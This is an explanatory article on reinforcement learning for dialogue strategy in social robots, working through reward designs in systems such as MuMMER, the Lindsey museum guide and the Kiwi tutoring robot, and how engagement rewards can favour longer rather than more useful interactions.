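# Reinforcement learning for dialogue strategies in social robots: reward design and the risk of optimising for engagement

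## How a social robot learns which dialogue strategy to use

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. Some greet visitors in shops, some tutor children, and some remind older people to eat or take their medication. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of the field, requires a social robot to have a body and be able to communicate with people, which excludes a chatbot on a phone because it has no body.

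Any robot that talks needs a way to choose how to conduct the conversation. It can joke or explain, press on with the task or chat, offer a hint or leave the person alone. Each of these is a dialogue strategy, which is distinct from the exact words used to carry it out. The rule that maps the robot's situation to a strategy is its policy. A programmer can write the policy by hand, or a program can learn it through reinforcement learning, by trying strategies, receiving a number called the reward in return, and shifting towards the strategies that bring higher rewards.

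Designers choose the reward, and in social robotics they have often chosen a measure of engagement, which is how involved a person is in the interaction. Engagement is usually inferred from gaze, expression, speech or time spent. The open question in this field is whether a robot that learns to hold someone's attention also benefits that person. Making progress on it requires understanding how the learning algorithm uses the reward.

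### A robot for a shopping centre

MuMMER, a project that the European Union funded from 2016, set out to build a helpful and entertaining robot for shopping centres, using the humanoid robot Pepper. Dialogue systems that find shops or book flights tend to be dull. Chatbots are more fun, but most cannot carry out tasks for the user. In *Combining chat and task-based multimodal dialogue for more engaging HRI* (human-robot interaction), Papaioannou and Lemon (2017) combined the two for MuMMER's robot and used reinforcement learning to find out when it should switch between them.

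The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. *Socially Engaging Interaction Management Component (Initial)*, a project report by Dondrup, Papaioannou and colleagues (2017), specifies most of them for this system.

The first part is a set of states. A state is all the information the learner has about the situation at one moment. Here it consists of twelve features, including the visitor's distance, whether the visitor is engaged, whether the speech recogniser had low confidence, whether the visitor has asked for a task, whether the robot has completed it, and what the robot did last. None of the twelve records how long the conversation has lasted or whether the visitor is in a hurry, so the policy cannot respond to either.

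The robot can take eight actions: perform a task, greet, say goodbye, chat, give directions, wait, confirm, and ask the visitor for a task. These are dialogue strategies in the sense above. Templates, a database and a chatbot turn the chosen action into speech.

The third part, the transitions, are the probabilities that one state follows another after a given action. After a bit of chat, for example, the visitor may answer, ask for a shoe shop or walk off. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, but the method Papaioannou and Lemon used does not need them.

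The robot receives +10 for each completed task, +100 for an appropriate greeting, +5 for each further turn of conversation, and −100 if the visitor leaves abruptly. The reward therefore combines task completion with engagement, which is measured crudely by the number of turns.

Last is the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count against present ones. The learner tries to maximise the sum

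$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. MuMMER used 0.99, on the reasoning that the robot should care about the long run. The choice matters more than it may seem to. At 0.99, twenty further turns of chat are worth about 91 points, and a conversation that never ended would be worth 500. A completed task is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.5 the endless conversation would also be worth 10, and the robot would have little reason to prolong anything. On paper the reward balances usefulness against engagement, but with these settings talk can easily outweigh tasks.

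### One step of learning

The learning method is Q-learning, which Akalin and Loutfi found to be the most common one in social robotics. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each turn the program corrects one entry:

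$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

R is the reward just received, and s′ is the robot's new state. The "max" term is the highest table entry for s′ over all available actions a′. The bracket is the error, calculated by subtracting the old estimate from what the action now appears to be worth. The learning rate α, here 0.1, is the fraction of the error that the program corrects in each update.

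This example of one update uses MuMMER's reward, α and γ, but the table entries are invented. A visitor has just received directions to a café and is still standing there. For this state the table holds 40 for chatting and 42 for asking whether the visitor needs anything else, so the current policy is to ask. This time the robot chats instead, as an experiment. The visitor replies, which earns +5, and the best entry for the new state is 50. The new estimate for chatting is 5 + 0.99 × 50 = 54.5. The error is 54.5 − 40 = 14.5, and the program adds a tenth of it to the entry, which rises from 40 to 41.45. If the same thing happens again, with the other entries unchanged, the entry rises to about 42.8, which is higher than the 42 for asking, so the policy for that state changes to chatting.

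Only 5 of those 54.5 points came from anything the visitor did. The rest came from the table's estimate of future rewards. Through these estimates, the method passes credit from the turns that earn rewards back to the turns that led to them. This can credit a good opening for the conversation it made possible, but it can also credit a strategy of putting off the end of a conversation.

The experiment in the example was deliberate, because a learner that always chose the action with the highest entry in the table would never test whether another action was better. The MuMMER program therefore chose at random 90 per cent of the time at first, and then less and less often as the table improved.

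### Bandits

A simpler kind of learner drops most of this machinery. A bandit (the name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine) picks among a few options and looks only at the immediate reward of each. Akalin and Loutfi describe it as the special case of reinforcement learning in which the next state does not depend on the action. There is no estimate of the future in the update, which shrinks to

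$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,R - Q(a)\,]$$

In the café example, a bandit would get +5 for either chatting or asking about another task, because both lead to one more turn. The +10 for completing that task would come a few turns later and would not be counted, so the bandit would learn the same value for both actions.

In exchange, a bandit learns quickly. With a handful of options and no states to tell apart, it may need only a few dozen trials, and a robot in someone's home does not get many more than that. One bandit in the survey chose how a chess-playing robot encouraged children, and its reward was the change in the estimated probability that the child was in a good mood. Bandits also have to experiment. Some occasionally pick an option at random, while others use subtler rules such as Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance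 of being the best.

A bandit does not look ahead, but it can still learn to prolong conversations, depending on what counts as one choice. If the robot picks a style for a whole session and the reward is the length of that session, a bandit will learn the style that keeps people longest.

### Why the practice partner is often a program

Q-learning has to visit each state many times, which is difficult when the robot learns directly from people. Akalin and Loutfi note that long interactions tire users, make them lose interest, and wear out the hardware. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans* (2023), on robots that assist older and disabled people, adds that data in this area are so sparse that developers often write the policy by hand. The usual workaround is to train the policy on a simulated user, a program that stands in for the person, as was done for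 MuMMER.

*Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (Rieser and Lemon, 2011) shows in detail how to build a simulated user for an in-car music player. Rieser and Lemon first had 21 people talk to what they thought was a machine, while a hidden human operator produced the answers. They sorted what these people said into a few types, such as adding information, repeating it, or changing the subject, and counted how often each type followed each kind of system turn. They then converted the counts into probabilities, which the simulated user uses to choose its replies. A quarter of the possible combinations never occurred in the data, so they filled the gaps by pooling similar situations. They also had the simulation treat 30 per cent of utterances as misheard. The policy trained on about 20,000 simulated dialogues, while the later test with 17 real people produced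 204 dialogues.

Real and simulated dialogues did not differ significantly in length or reward under the learned policy. But under a comparison policy that imitated the average human operator, dialogues took 8.4 turns in simulation and 5.9 with real people. Real people volunteered the most specific detail at once, while simulated users mostly supplied whatever the system had just asked for. This flaw showed up with the comparison policy because it asked more questions. It is therefore hard to vouch for a simulator in general, since its accuracy depends on the policy it is used with.

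With an engagement reward, a flaw of this kind can affect the robot's behaviour as well as distort a measurement. MuMMER's reward gives 5 points for each turn and deducts 100 for an abrupt departure, so another turn of chat raises the expected reward as long as fewer than roughly one visitor in twenty walks off at that point. Suppose the simulated visitor walks off one time in fifty and real visitors one time in ten (both rates are invented). Each turn of chat then gains 3 points on average in training but loses 5 in the shopping centre. The policy would have learned to chat with people who want to leave, and the training results would not show this.

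A simulated user of this sort predicts what a person will say or do next, but it does not model their mood afterwards or their life outside the conversation. Even with better data of the same kind, it can supply a reward for turns or completed tasks but not for wellbeing, unless someone first builds a model of how conversations affect wellbeing.

### What the trained policy did with real people

Papaioannou and Lemon first tested their policy on ten people, who talked to an animated face because the work on Pepper came later. Conversations lasted 136.8 seconds on average, compared with 112.8 seconds with hand-written rules, and Papaioannou and Lemon concluded that the learned policy was more engaging. It may have been, but training had rewarded turns, so successful learning would be expected to produce longer conversations whether or not people enjoyed them. The sample was also very small.

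The test on a robot is better evidence, but it supports a different claim, that it helps to let the robot chat. *Hybrid chat and task dialogue for more engaging HRI using reinforcement learning* (Papaioannou, Dondrup and colleagues, 2017) compared a version that could chat and do tasks with one that could only do tasks. People rated the first as significantly more pleasant, and it completed about as many tasks. This comparison doesn't show whether a learned rule for when to chat works better than a written one.

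A third study gives reason to doubt that more turns mean more engagement. In *Sympathy Begins with a Smile, Intelligence Begins with a Word*, Novikova, Dondrup and colleagues (2017) had 41 people, nearly all students, talk to a Pepper robot with a pre-trained policy of this kind while imagining that they had just walked into a shopping centre. The more turns people needed for the same number of tasks, the more ignorant and unintelligent they found the robot. Repeated apologies may be why, since seven of the robot's ten most frequent three-word sequences in the transcripts were pieces of the same apology for not being able to help. A robot rewarded with +5 per turn gets the same reward for a turn spent apologising as for one spent telling a good joke.

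### From the telephone to the companion robot

Rewarding a system for more turns would have seemed odd to the people who first applied reinforcement learning to dialogue, because they worked on telephone services, where a long call usually meant something had gone wrong.

An early example is ELVIS, which read people their email over the phone. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) had it learn whether to lead the caller step by step or leave the initiative to the caller, and how to summarise and read out messages. ELVIS tried strategies at random during 219 calls from 73 people, with no simulated user, and Walker reduced the learning problem to 18 states so that those calls would provide enough data.

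Walker's main worry was the reward, because task completion, user satisfaction and the caller's effort each seemed inadequate alone. Callers therefore filled in a satisfaction questionnaire, and Walker used regression to find which logged measurements predicted their answers. The resulting formula served as the reward at the end of each call. It gave most weight to how well ELVIS had understood the caller, and some to whether callers thought they had completed the task. It did not include call length, which had also been a candidate.

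Six new people then tried the learned policy. Their average satisfaction was 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, up from 27.5 during training, even though average call length had grown from about 312 to 369 seconds. With only six people, the gain is just barely statistically significant. This is an early example of a reward estimated from users' opinions of the system, and of satisfaction rising along with call length when the reward did not include length. A reward fitted to data can also include terms that no designer would have chosen. This one gave a small positive weight to the share of utterances that ELVIS rejected as unintelligible, so a call with more rejections scored higher, other things being equal. Overlap with the other measure of understanding may explain this weight.

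Other task systems commonly penalised dialogue length directly. Rieser and Lemon cite one that gave +10 for completing the task and −1 for every turn, and remark that the ratio has no empirical basis. They fitted their own reward to drivers' ratings of how easy it was to get the music they wanted, and it also gave a strongly negative weight to the number of turns. Rewards for physical robots can penalise length too. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that takes customers' orders and earns 350 points for serving someone, but loses one point at a time while the order is in progress.

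Robots that entertain or keep people company often reward turns, which those systems penalised. MuMMER's reward gives +5 per turn, and Oliver Lemon co-authored both that reward and the one for the car. The rewards differ because a turn in the car is a burden the driver accepts to get something else, while in an entertaining chat the turn is supposed to be what the visitor came for. The number of turns therefore has no fixed relation to what a person gets out of a conversation, and the sign of the reward depends on what the designer thinks the robot is for. Under MuMMER's settings, twenty extra turns are worth +91; at −1 per turn they would be worth −18, and the same algorithm would learn to end the conversation. A robot that gives directions one minute and keeps a lonely visitor company the next would need both signs and a way to tell which applies.

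### Who writes the words now

The systems so far chose from a short menu because templates or a simple chatbot supplied the wording. Large language models now supply much of it. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use such models, describes them as replacing fixed dialogue trees and adapting tone and emotion to the user, often alongside hand-written rules that keep delays short. If the robot also has a learner, the learner typically picks the strategy or style and the language model writes the sentences. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), for example, compares rewards for a robot that adjusts its way of speaking while it talks to the public. This division is practical because a few hundred conversations can teach a program to choose among eight options but not to compose sentences.

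Reinforcement learning can also train the language model itself. In *SocialRL* (2026), the actions are tokens, the word fragments a model uses to build text, and the state consists of the scenario, the speaker's private goal and the dialogue so far. The model receives a reward after each completed utterance. This is the same decision process with far more possible actions, so the reward can shape how the model phrases every sentence as well as whether it chooses a joke or an explanation.

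Most talking robots in the research literature do not learn their dialogue strategy from a reward. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 papers and found that 45 used a hand-written dialogue manager, 12 a probabilistic one and 11 a mixture. Some of the probabilistic systems use methods other than reinforcement learning, so robots that learn their strategies from a reward make up at most about a third of the sample, and probably much less. There appears to be no comparable count for robots on sale, so the number that learn this way is unknown. MuMMER's history gives some reason not to assume that many do. When its Pepper robot spent three months in the Ideapark shopping centre in Finland in 2019, it ran on a different conversational framework, with planners and a set of specialised chatbots. *MuMMER* (Foster, Craenen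 and colleagues, 2019) describes that system and mentions no reinforcement learning of dialogue strategy.

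## The case for rewarding engagement

A robot can only help people who pay attention to it. Lindsey, a robot that guides visitors round an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England, gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days, but visitors stayed to the end of only about 18 per cent of them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022), in *Learning on the Job*, therefore set out to reward the robot for keeping visitors engaged. Kang, Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human–Robot Interactions*, argue that even a very advanced social robot may fail to deliver the teaching, therapy or company it was built for if people stop interacting with it.

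According to this argument, people must engage to benefit at all. That can be true even if people who engage more do not benefit more. But once a visitor is attending closely enough to follow the tour, the argument is no reason to seek more attention.

Engagement is also much easier to observe than most benefits. A learner needs many rewards, and a questionnaire supplies at most a few per conversation, usually after the moment it asks about has passed. Sorrentino, Fiorini and Cavallo (2024), in *From the Definition to the Automatic Assessment of Engagement in Human–Robot Interaction*, call this delay a time-discrepancy problem. A camera that produces one estimate a second gives 600 readings in ten minutes, although neighbouring readings largely repeat each other. Ritschel, Baur and André (2017), in *Adapting a robot's linguistic style based on socially-aware reinforcement learning*, wanted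 feedback that arrives during the conversation, takes no effort from the user and works for any task, and they argue that body language meets all of these requirements. Reinforcement learning then lets the robot follow changes in the user's taste, because the robot keeps experimenting. Ritschel and colleagues also wanted users not to notice the robot adapting to them, which keeps the conversation natural but also means that users cannot object.

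People also differ in the robot personality they prefer. Some experiments found that people prefer a robot with a personality like their own, while another found that the preference depends on the task. A designer cannot tell from these findings whether the robot should be chatty or reserved with the next person, but a robot that can sense engagement can try both.

The case for rewarding engagement is strongest when the task provides no other measure of success. A tutoring robot can use test results, but a storytelling robot has no comparable measure. Where a task does provide one, Ritschel and colleagues themselves expect that combining it with social signals will work best.

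### What engagement means

In a common definition, which Poggi proposed in 2007, engagement is the value a participant places on being together with the other participants and continuing the interaction. This value is in the person's mind, so no sensor can read it directly. Any engagement reward is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Under this definition, staying is also different from being engaged, because a person may stay out of politeness or leave a conversation they value to catch a bus.

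Poggi defines engagement as a state, which has some level at each moment. In *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, a review of 169 papers, Oertel, Castellano and colleagues (2020) contrast this with definitions of engagement as a process. The best known of these, by Sidner and colleagues, covers how people start, maintain and end their perceived connection to each other. A reward for the level of engagement counts each engaged moment but gives no credit for ending the interaction well, which is part of engagement under the process definition. MuMMER's reward covers parts of the process, such as the greeting and an abrupt departure, as well as keeping the interaction going.

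A definition of engagement also needs to specify whether the person is engaged with the robot (social engagement) or with what they are doing together (task engagement). A child absorbed in a puzzle may be ignoring the robot that set it, which is fine if the robot is a tutor but a failure if it is meant to be a playmate. Oertel and colleagues found that papers often do not separate the two, and that most do not define engagement directly.

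Definitions of engagement are no more consistent in the wider field of human-computer interaction. In *What is User Engagement?*, Jansen, Guan and colleagues (2025) collected 181 definitions from 241 articles and used a language model to score each pair's similarity in meaning from 0 to 1. About 96 per cent of the pairs scored below 0.5. Differences in wording may explain some of the low scores, but Jansen and colleagues concluded that researchers should, for now, use "engagement" as a category label and measure specific things under it.

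### How the measures come apart

Gaze is the most common clue to engagement, but it can mislead when there is something other than the robot to look at. A museum visitor, for example, has to look away from a robot to study the exhibit it is describing. One established scheme handles this by counting moments when both parties look at the same object. Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation Using Deep Q-Network*, used that scheme for a reward but left out this part because their recordings contained no such objects. In a museum, the reduced version would miss the visitors most absorbed in the exhibits.

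Smiles are a better sign of engagement in some settings than in others. In *Adapting conversational strategies in information-giving human-agent interaction*, Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2022) analysed NoXi, a set of video recordings in which experts explain their subject to novices. Smiles and open arms were the strongest signs of what human annotators had judged to be high engagement. But someone listening closely to a sad story would probably not smile much.

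Elapsed time is a weaker guide to engagement. In the same recordings, the novices' engagement declined slightly during the conversation, but time explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. The number of turns is also unreliable because it can include turns like the many apologies made by Novikova and colleagues' Pepper robot.

Whether people want to talk to a robot again may depend more on how interesting they found the conversation than on whether it made the robot seem more pleasant. Kang and colleagues had 68 people talk for about six minutes on average with Nadine, a humanoid robot that uses a large language model. People rated Nadine as more pleasant afterwards than before (3.7 out of 5, up from 2.9), but this change did not significantly predict whether they wanted to talk to it again. The correlation was 0.22, and a sample of this size cannot rule out a modest link. How interesting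 they found the conversation was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68. Both of those answers came from the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the correlation, and the study recorded intentions to return, not actual visits.

By choosing one of these measures, a designer therefore also chooses what the robot will learn. Jokes will earn high rewards if the measure is smiles, but a robot rewarded for return visits might do better by stopping a story halfway.

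### A guide that learned from its visitors

Lindsey's engagement sensor is a neural network that imitates human observers. To build it, Del Duchetto, Baxter and Hanheide (2020, *Are you still with me?*) had three people watch video from the robot's head camera and move a joystick according to how engaged the visitors looked. The observers agreed moderately, and more so over longer stretches. Their ratings correlated at 0.56 on average when smoothed over one second and at 0.72 over 26 seconds.

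The network takes in one second of video and returns a score from 0 to 1 within a twentieth of a second, which is fast enough for a reward. But the score is rough: on new video from the museum, its mean squared error was 0.126, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35. The network was better at telling interaction from no interaction. On recordings of other people with a Pepper robot, it had an 88 per cent chance of scoring a random moment of interaction above a random moment without one. It also gives one score for everyone in view, so it can't score a bored child separately from the rest of a family.

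During a tour, Lindsey chooses among eleven actions, such as leading visitors to an exhibit, describing it, adding more detail and ending the tour. The program averages the sensor's readings over each action and classes the result as low, medium or high. It then draws the reward at random from the matching third of the scale, so medium engagement gives a reward between 1/3 and 2/3. These bands are about as wide as the sensor's typical error, though averaging over a long action should remove some of that error.

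The robot learns with UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which counts what has followed each action in each situation and uses these counts to compute a new policy before every tour. Actions with few trials get a bonus that shrinks as the trials accumulate, so the robot explores without acting at random. Every reward is positive and the algorithm does not discount later ones, so each additional action raises the total. Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that this favours longer tours.

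Lindsey had followed a fixed order of exhibits since 2019, and the algorithm started from the records of thousands of these tours. It then learned for eight weeks, starting in December 2021, from tours that visitors requested. Visitors reached 22.8 per cent more exhibits than on the fixed tours, and the rate of completed tours rose by about 30 per cent. When Del Duchetto and Hanheide switched back to the fixed policy for two weeks, both figures returned to roughly their old levels. Two weeks is short, and they did not assign visitors to the policies at random, but this is still fairly good evidence that the learned policy caused the increases.

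The sensor detected less engagement during the learning weeks, even though the robot was learning to increase engagement. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks interfered with the sensor. That could be right, but the readings were also lower than in the following two weeks, so this explanation requires that fewer visitors were wearing masks by then. Another possible explanation is that a reward based on total engagement could favour a longer, less engaging tour. Six actions at an engagement of 0.5 earn 3 points, while four actions at 0.6 earn 2.4. Longer tours also keep people in the average who would previously have left. Either way, tour length and sensed engagement moved in opposite directions, although the study had treated one as a sign of the other.

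The learned policy was otherwise fairly sensible. It added detail more often at the first few stops, and later only when visitors looked at least moderately engaged. On the fixed tours, Lindsey had asked visitors whether they wanted more detail, which they could have answered in a second. Under the learned policy, the robot decided for them using a camera estimate of their engagement. Del Duchetto and Hanheide did not measure what visitors learned or whether they enjoyed the tour.

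### Rewarding a rise in engagement

Ritschel and colleagues rewarded their robot, a Reeti, for the change in engagement instead of its level. The robot describes characters from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in one of five styles, from very introverted to very extraverted. It hedges and stutters in the introverted styles, while in the extraverted ones it talks longer, adds "isn't she?" and calls the listener "buddy". Before each description, it can keep its current style or move one step in either direction. The state combines the current style with an engagement estimate that has five levels. This gives only 25 states, few enough for Q-learning to make some progress within a short conversation.

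A Kinect depth camera tracks the listener's head and posture. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain clues into a probability, then turns signs such as leaning forward, crossing the arms or looking away into an engagement estimate, E, five times a second. The reward is the estimate after a description minus the estimate before it:

$$R_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$$

Over a whole conversation, most of these differences cancel, so the total reward is roughly the final engagement level minus the first. Unlike Lindsey, a robot with this reward cannot build up a large total simply by continuing to talk. It also gains nothing by boring someone and then winning them back, because the fall subtracts as much as the recovery adds. Ritschel and colleagues' simulation weakened this property by giving a reward of +0.5 whenever engagement held steady.

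In that simulation, the robot gave 30 descriptions to each of 30 simulated listeners, whose preferred style changed at random twice. Without sensing noise, the average reward approached 0.5, which means the robot usually found the preferred style and stayed with it. Ritschel and colleagues also built a working prototype with about three minutes of material, but they reported no trial with participants. The study therefore shows that the method can track a preference in simulation, but it did not measure whether anyone benefits.

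They acknowledge that a swear word might revive a listener's attention but might also annoy the listener if the robot swears too often. The robot's state does not record how often it has used such a tactic, so the policy cannot distinguish the first use from the tenth.

### Learning without a live audience

Hussain and colleagues used recordings instead of live practice to train a program to decide when a robot should laugh while someone else is speaking. Such a laugh is a backchannel, a signal from the listener like a nod or an "uh-huh". The recordings were about ten hours of paired conversations among ten actors, with one actor in each pair standing in for the robot and the other for the user. The program takes in 209 features of the user's speech forty times a second and chooses each time whether to laugh. The reward is the pace of "connection events" in a 15-second window, which are eye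 contact, smooth changes of speaker, and backchannels, including laughs.

The learner was a deep Q-network, which replaces the table used in Q-learning with a neural network that can handle states not encountered in training. Its discount factor was 0.99, the same as MuMMER's, but it applied every 25 milliseconds instead of once per turn, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 2 per cent of an immediate one. MuMMER's setting gave weight to the whole conversation, while this one gave weight only to the next few seconds, apart from whatever the 15-second window took in.

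From the recordings, Hussain and colleagues estimated that the new policy would earn a total reward of 27.6, compared with 23.2 for the actors' own behaviour. It would also have laughed for up to 46 seconds at a stretch, while the longest laugh by an actor was 9 seconds. An older algorithm trained on the same data produced a laugh of 198 seconds. They trace the excess laughter to the data, in which rewards were higher during stretches that contained laughs. The actors presumably laughed when a conversation was already going well, and a program that learns only from recordings can easily treat the laughter as the cause. Laughs also counted as connection events, which may have raised the reward directly. Hussain and colleagues did not test the policy with people, so they did not measure real engagement or any benefit from it. They propose limiting how long the robot can laugh.

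Galland and colleagues built more of their limits into the reward. They trained a museum guide called Camille, an animated character on a screen rather than a robot, to talk about paintings. Camille chooses among seven dialogue strategies, including giving information, asking what the visitor already knows, joking and offering an opinion. The learner was again a deep Q-network, trained on simulated users. Some liked jokes and opinions, some wanted only information, and some liked both. The system estimates engagement, E, from smiles, nods, gaze, arm position and whether the user is speaking. The full reward is as follows, where E runs from 0 to 1, n is the number of times Camille has given information, and t is the number of turns so far.

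| What the program rewards | Amount |
|---|---|
| Information given | −200 + 400 × (n − 3)/3, up to a maximum of 200 |
| Finishing a topic | +2 |
| User walks away | −200 |
| Length of the conversation | −0.001 × exp(0.3t) |
| Engagement of 0.5 or more | 0.01 × (exp(2E) − 1) |
| Engagement below 0.5 | E − 0.5 |
| Change in engagement | E minus its previous value |
| Question at the wrong time | −0.5 |
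| Same social strategy twice in a row | −1,000 |

The largest weights have little to do with engagement. Giving information three times scores −200 and giving it six times scores +200, so each item from the fourth to the sixth adds about 133 points. A turn with a fully engaged user adds about 0.06 for the level of engagement, and a turn with a completely bored user subtracts 0.5. The reward penalises boredom about eight times as heavily as it rewards full engagement, but both amounts are tiny compared with the points for giving information. Camille could recite six facts to someone who was not listening and lose only a few points, provided that the person did not walk away. Engagement matters in this reward mainly because a bored user might leave, which carries a penalty of 200. The −1,000 for repeating a social strategy outweighs everything else and effectively bans telling two jokes in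 a row.

The length term subtracts points as a conversation goes on, whereas MuMMER adds 5 points per turn. The penalty is negligible at first, but from about the fourteenth turn it exceeds the reward for full engagement, and by the thirtieth it is about 8 points a turn. The discount factor of 0.8 also leaves little reason to prolong a conversation. A designer can therefore reward engagement without rewarding endless talk, although the engagement terms here ended up with very little weight.

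The gain was also small. Simulated users' engagement averaged 0.63 with the trained policy and 0.60 with a hand-written one. It rose for users who liked information but fell for those who wanted only social talk, since their preference conflicted with the agent's task. Galland and colleagues then showed 120 people videos of Camille talking to an unseen simulated visitor. Among the 82 people in the final analysis, the perceived quality of the conversation did not differ significantly between the two policies. The study did not measure any benefit to a real user. The questionnaire asked whether the visitor had learned something, but the visitor was a program, and the reward counts the information Camille gives whether or not anyone takes it in.

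### Does novelty inflate the signal?

Someone who has rarely met a robot tends to respond to it more warmly because it is new. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* calls this the novelty effect and notes that researchers usually treat it as noise. The objection to engagement rewards is that early engagement readings may reflect the robot's newness more than its choice of strategy, so the robot would learn from a signal that will soon fade.

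A learner only needs to compare strategies, so if novelty raises every reading by the same amount, the better strategy still scores higher. This fails when the program adds up rewards over an interaction of variable length, as Lindsey's does, because a constant bonus at every step favours longer interactions. A constant bonus cancels out in the storyteller's reward.

If novelty fades while the robot is learning, the strategies it tried first will look better than they are. Ordinary Q-learning eventually corrects this. At a learning rate of 0.1, an early reading loses nine tenths of its weight after 22 further updates to the same entry. Lindsey's algorithm instead gives old and new tours equal weight, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that it would not detect a change in visitors' behaviour in situations it had already explored well.

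The best evidence against the objection comes from long deployments. Lindsey had first appeared in the museum almost three years before the learning phase began, and the gains disappeared when the fixed policy returned for the last two weeks. The robot was presumably about as new to visitors in those two weeks as in the eight before, so novelty does not explain the difference. But most visitors probably met Lindsey only once. The result shows that a learned policy can keep people engaged when they are new to the robot, which may be all a museum needs, but a companion robot at home has to keep the same person interested for months.

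Evidence on long-term engagement is thin, since Oertel and colleagues found only four papers explicitly about it. In one, 16 children played chess with an empathetic robot once a week for five weeks, and their ratings of engagement were about the same at the end as at the start. In another, older people used an on-screen agent for 102 days on average, and varied dialogue sustained their engagement better than repetitive dialogue did. These results suggest that engagement can last beyond the first few weeks and that how an agent talks affects whether it does, both of which must be true for an engagement reward to be useful.

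Other long studies found a clearer decline. *The robot that stayed* reports that in a nine-week trial in a primary school, children played with the robot less and less, and by the eighth week treated it as an ordinary member of the class. It also describes a robot in a toddlers' playroom that performed dance routines for variety but was no longer the centre of attention after about two months. Nobody knows exactly how long novelty lasts. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, caregivers had ten sessions with a robot over five weeks, and the paper says even this might have been too short to see the initial fascination decline.

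A decline of this kind is not always a loss. The schoolchildren had grown used to the robot, much as people grow used to each other, and they cooperated on a display about its character. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, about isolated students who lived with a robot pet, draws on research showing that people want both novelty and predictability in their relationships. A sensor that measures visible interest would probably register growing familiarity as falling engagement, and a robot rewarded on that measure might respond by trying new behaviours. None of the four systems in this section learned from the same person over several weeks, so it is unclear whether this would happen.

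## The case for rewarding the result the robot is there to produce

A school that buys a tutoring robot wants its pupils to learn, and a clinic that buys a therapy robot wants its patients to recover a skill. Some designers therefore reward the robot for that result and treat engagement as at most a means to it. A robot rewarded for how much pupils learn can learn to tell jokes if they help, and will drop them if they only pass the time.

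A learner's progress takes longer to show than engagement, so a robot rewarded for it receives fewer rewards. Designers have dealt with this by rewarding a proxy for learning that the robot can observe after every exercise, or by adding an engagement term to the reward.

### Rewarding the hardest game a child can manage

Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, placed a small tabletop robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven, for 41 days on average. Kiwi introduces itself as a space explorer who needs help getting home, and the child helps by playing games on a tablet, most of them about counting, comparing or sorting. There are ten games with five levels of difficulty each, and a Q-learning program chooses the level. If c is the level and m the number of mistakes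 the child makes, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } m \le 5 \\ -c & \text{if } m > 5 \end{cases}$$

A robot rewarded only for correct answers would learn to stay at level 1. This reward instead adds the level number when the child makes no more than five mistakes in a game and subtracts it when the child makes more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a child stays within the limit in 98 per cent of games at level 2, 85 per cent at level 3 and 70 per cent at level 4. The average rewards are then 1.92, 2.1 and 1.6, so the program would choose level 3. A separate learner chose how much help to give after a mistake, and its reward favoured the least help that kept the child within the limit.

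Clabaugh and colleagues measured the result with a standard achievement test that was not used to calculate the reward. The children gained about 7 points on each of two maths subtests, on a scale where the national average is around 100. These gains were moderate, but the study had no control group, and all the children were also in full-time educational and therapeutic programmes. Scores also rose for children whose robot never settled on a suitable level, so the gains are weak evidence that the reward helped.

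The program needed more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, before its choices began to settle. Until then, children who needed easy games got many that were too hard, and Clabaugh and colleagues suspect this is why those children were less engaged. Overall, the seven children with usable video were engaged about 65 per cent of the time, with no decline over the month, even though the program was not rewarded for engagement.

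The reward measures how hard a game a child can do, which is a weakness because the robot earns as much from a child who could already do it as from one who has just learned how. One of the oldest children, for example, made few mistakes at the highest level, which earns the maximum reward, but improved only marginally on the test.

### Half learning, half engagement

Tega, a robot that acts as a child's peer, tells stories from picture books and asks questions about them, and the child then retells the story. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, used Q-learning to choose among 81 books for each child. The program classes every sentence by whether it contains a word that is new to the child and whether its grammar is below, at or above the child's level. It learns which kinds of sentence earn the most from that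 child and looks for books that contain them. The reward is

$$R = 0.5 \times \text{engagement} + 0.5 \times \text{learning}$$

The engagement part ranges from 25 to 100 if the child answers the robot's question and from −100 to −25 if not, with higher values for more expressive faces. For the learning part, the program checks the child's retelling for the robot's phrases. It gives −100 if it finds none and 0 for a simple phrase made of known words. A phrase with either a new word or grammar at or above the child's level scores 50, and a phrase with both scores 100. Park and colleagues included engagement to keep the program from always choosing the hardest story.

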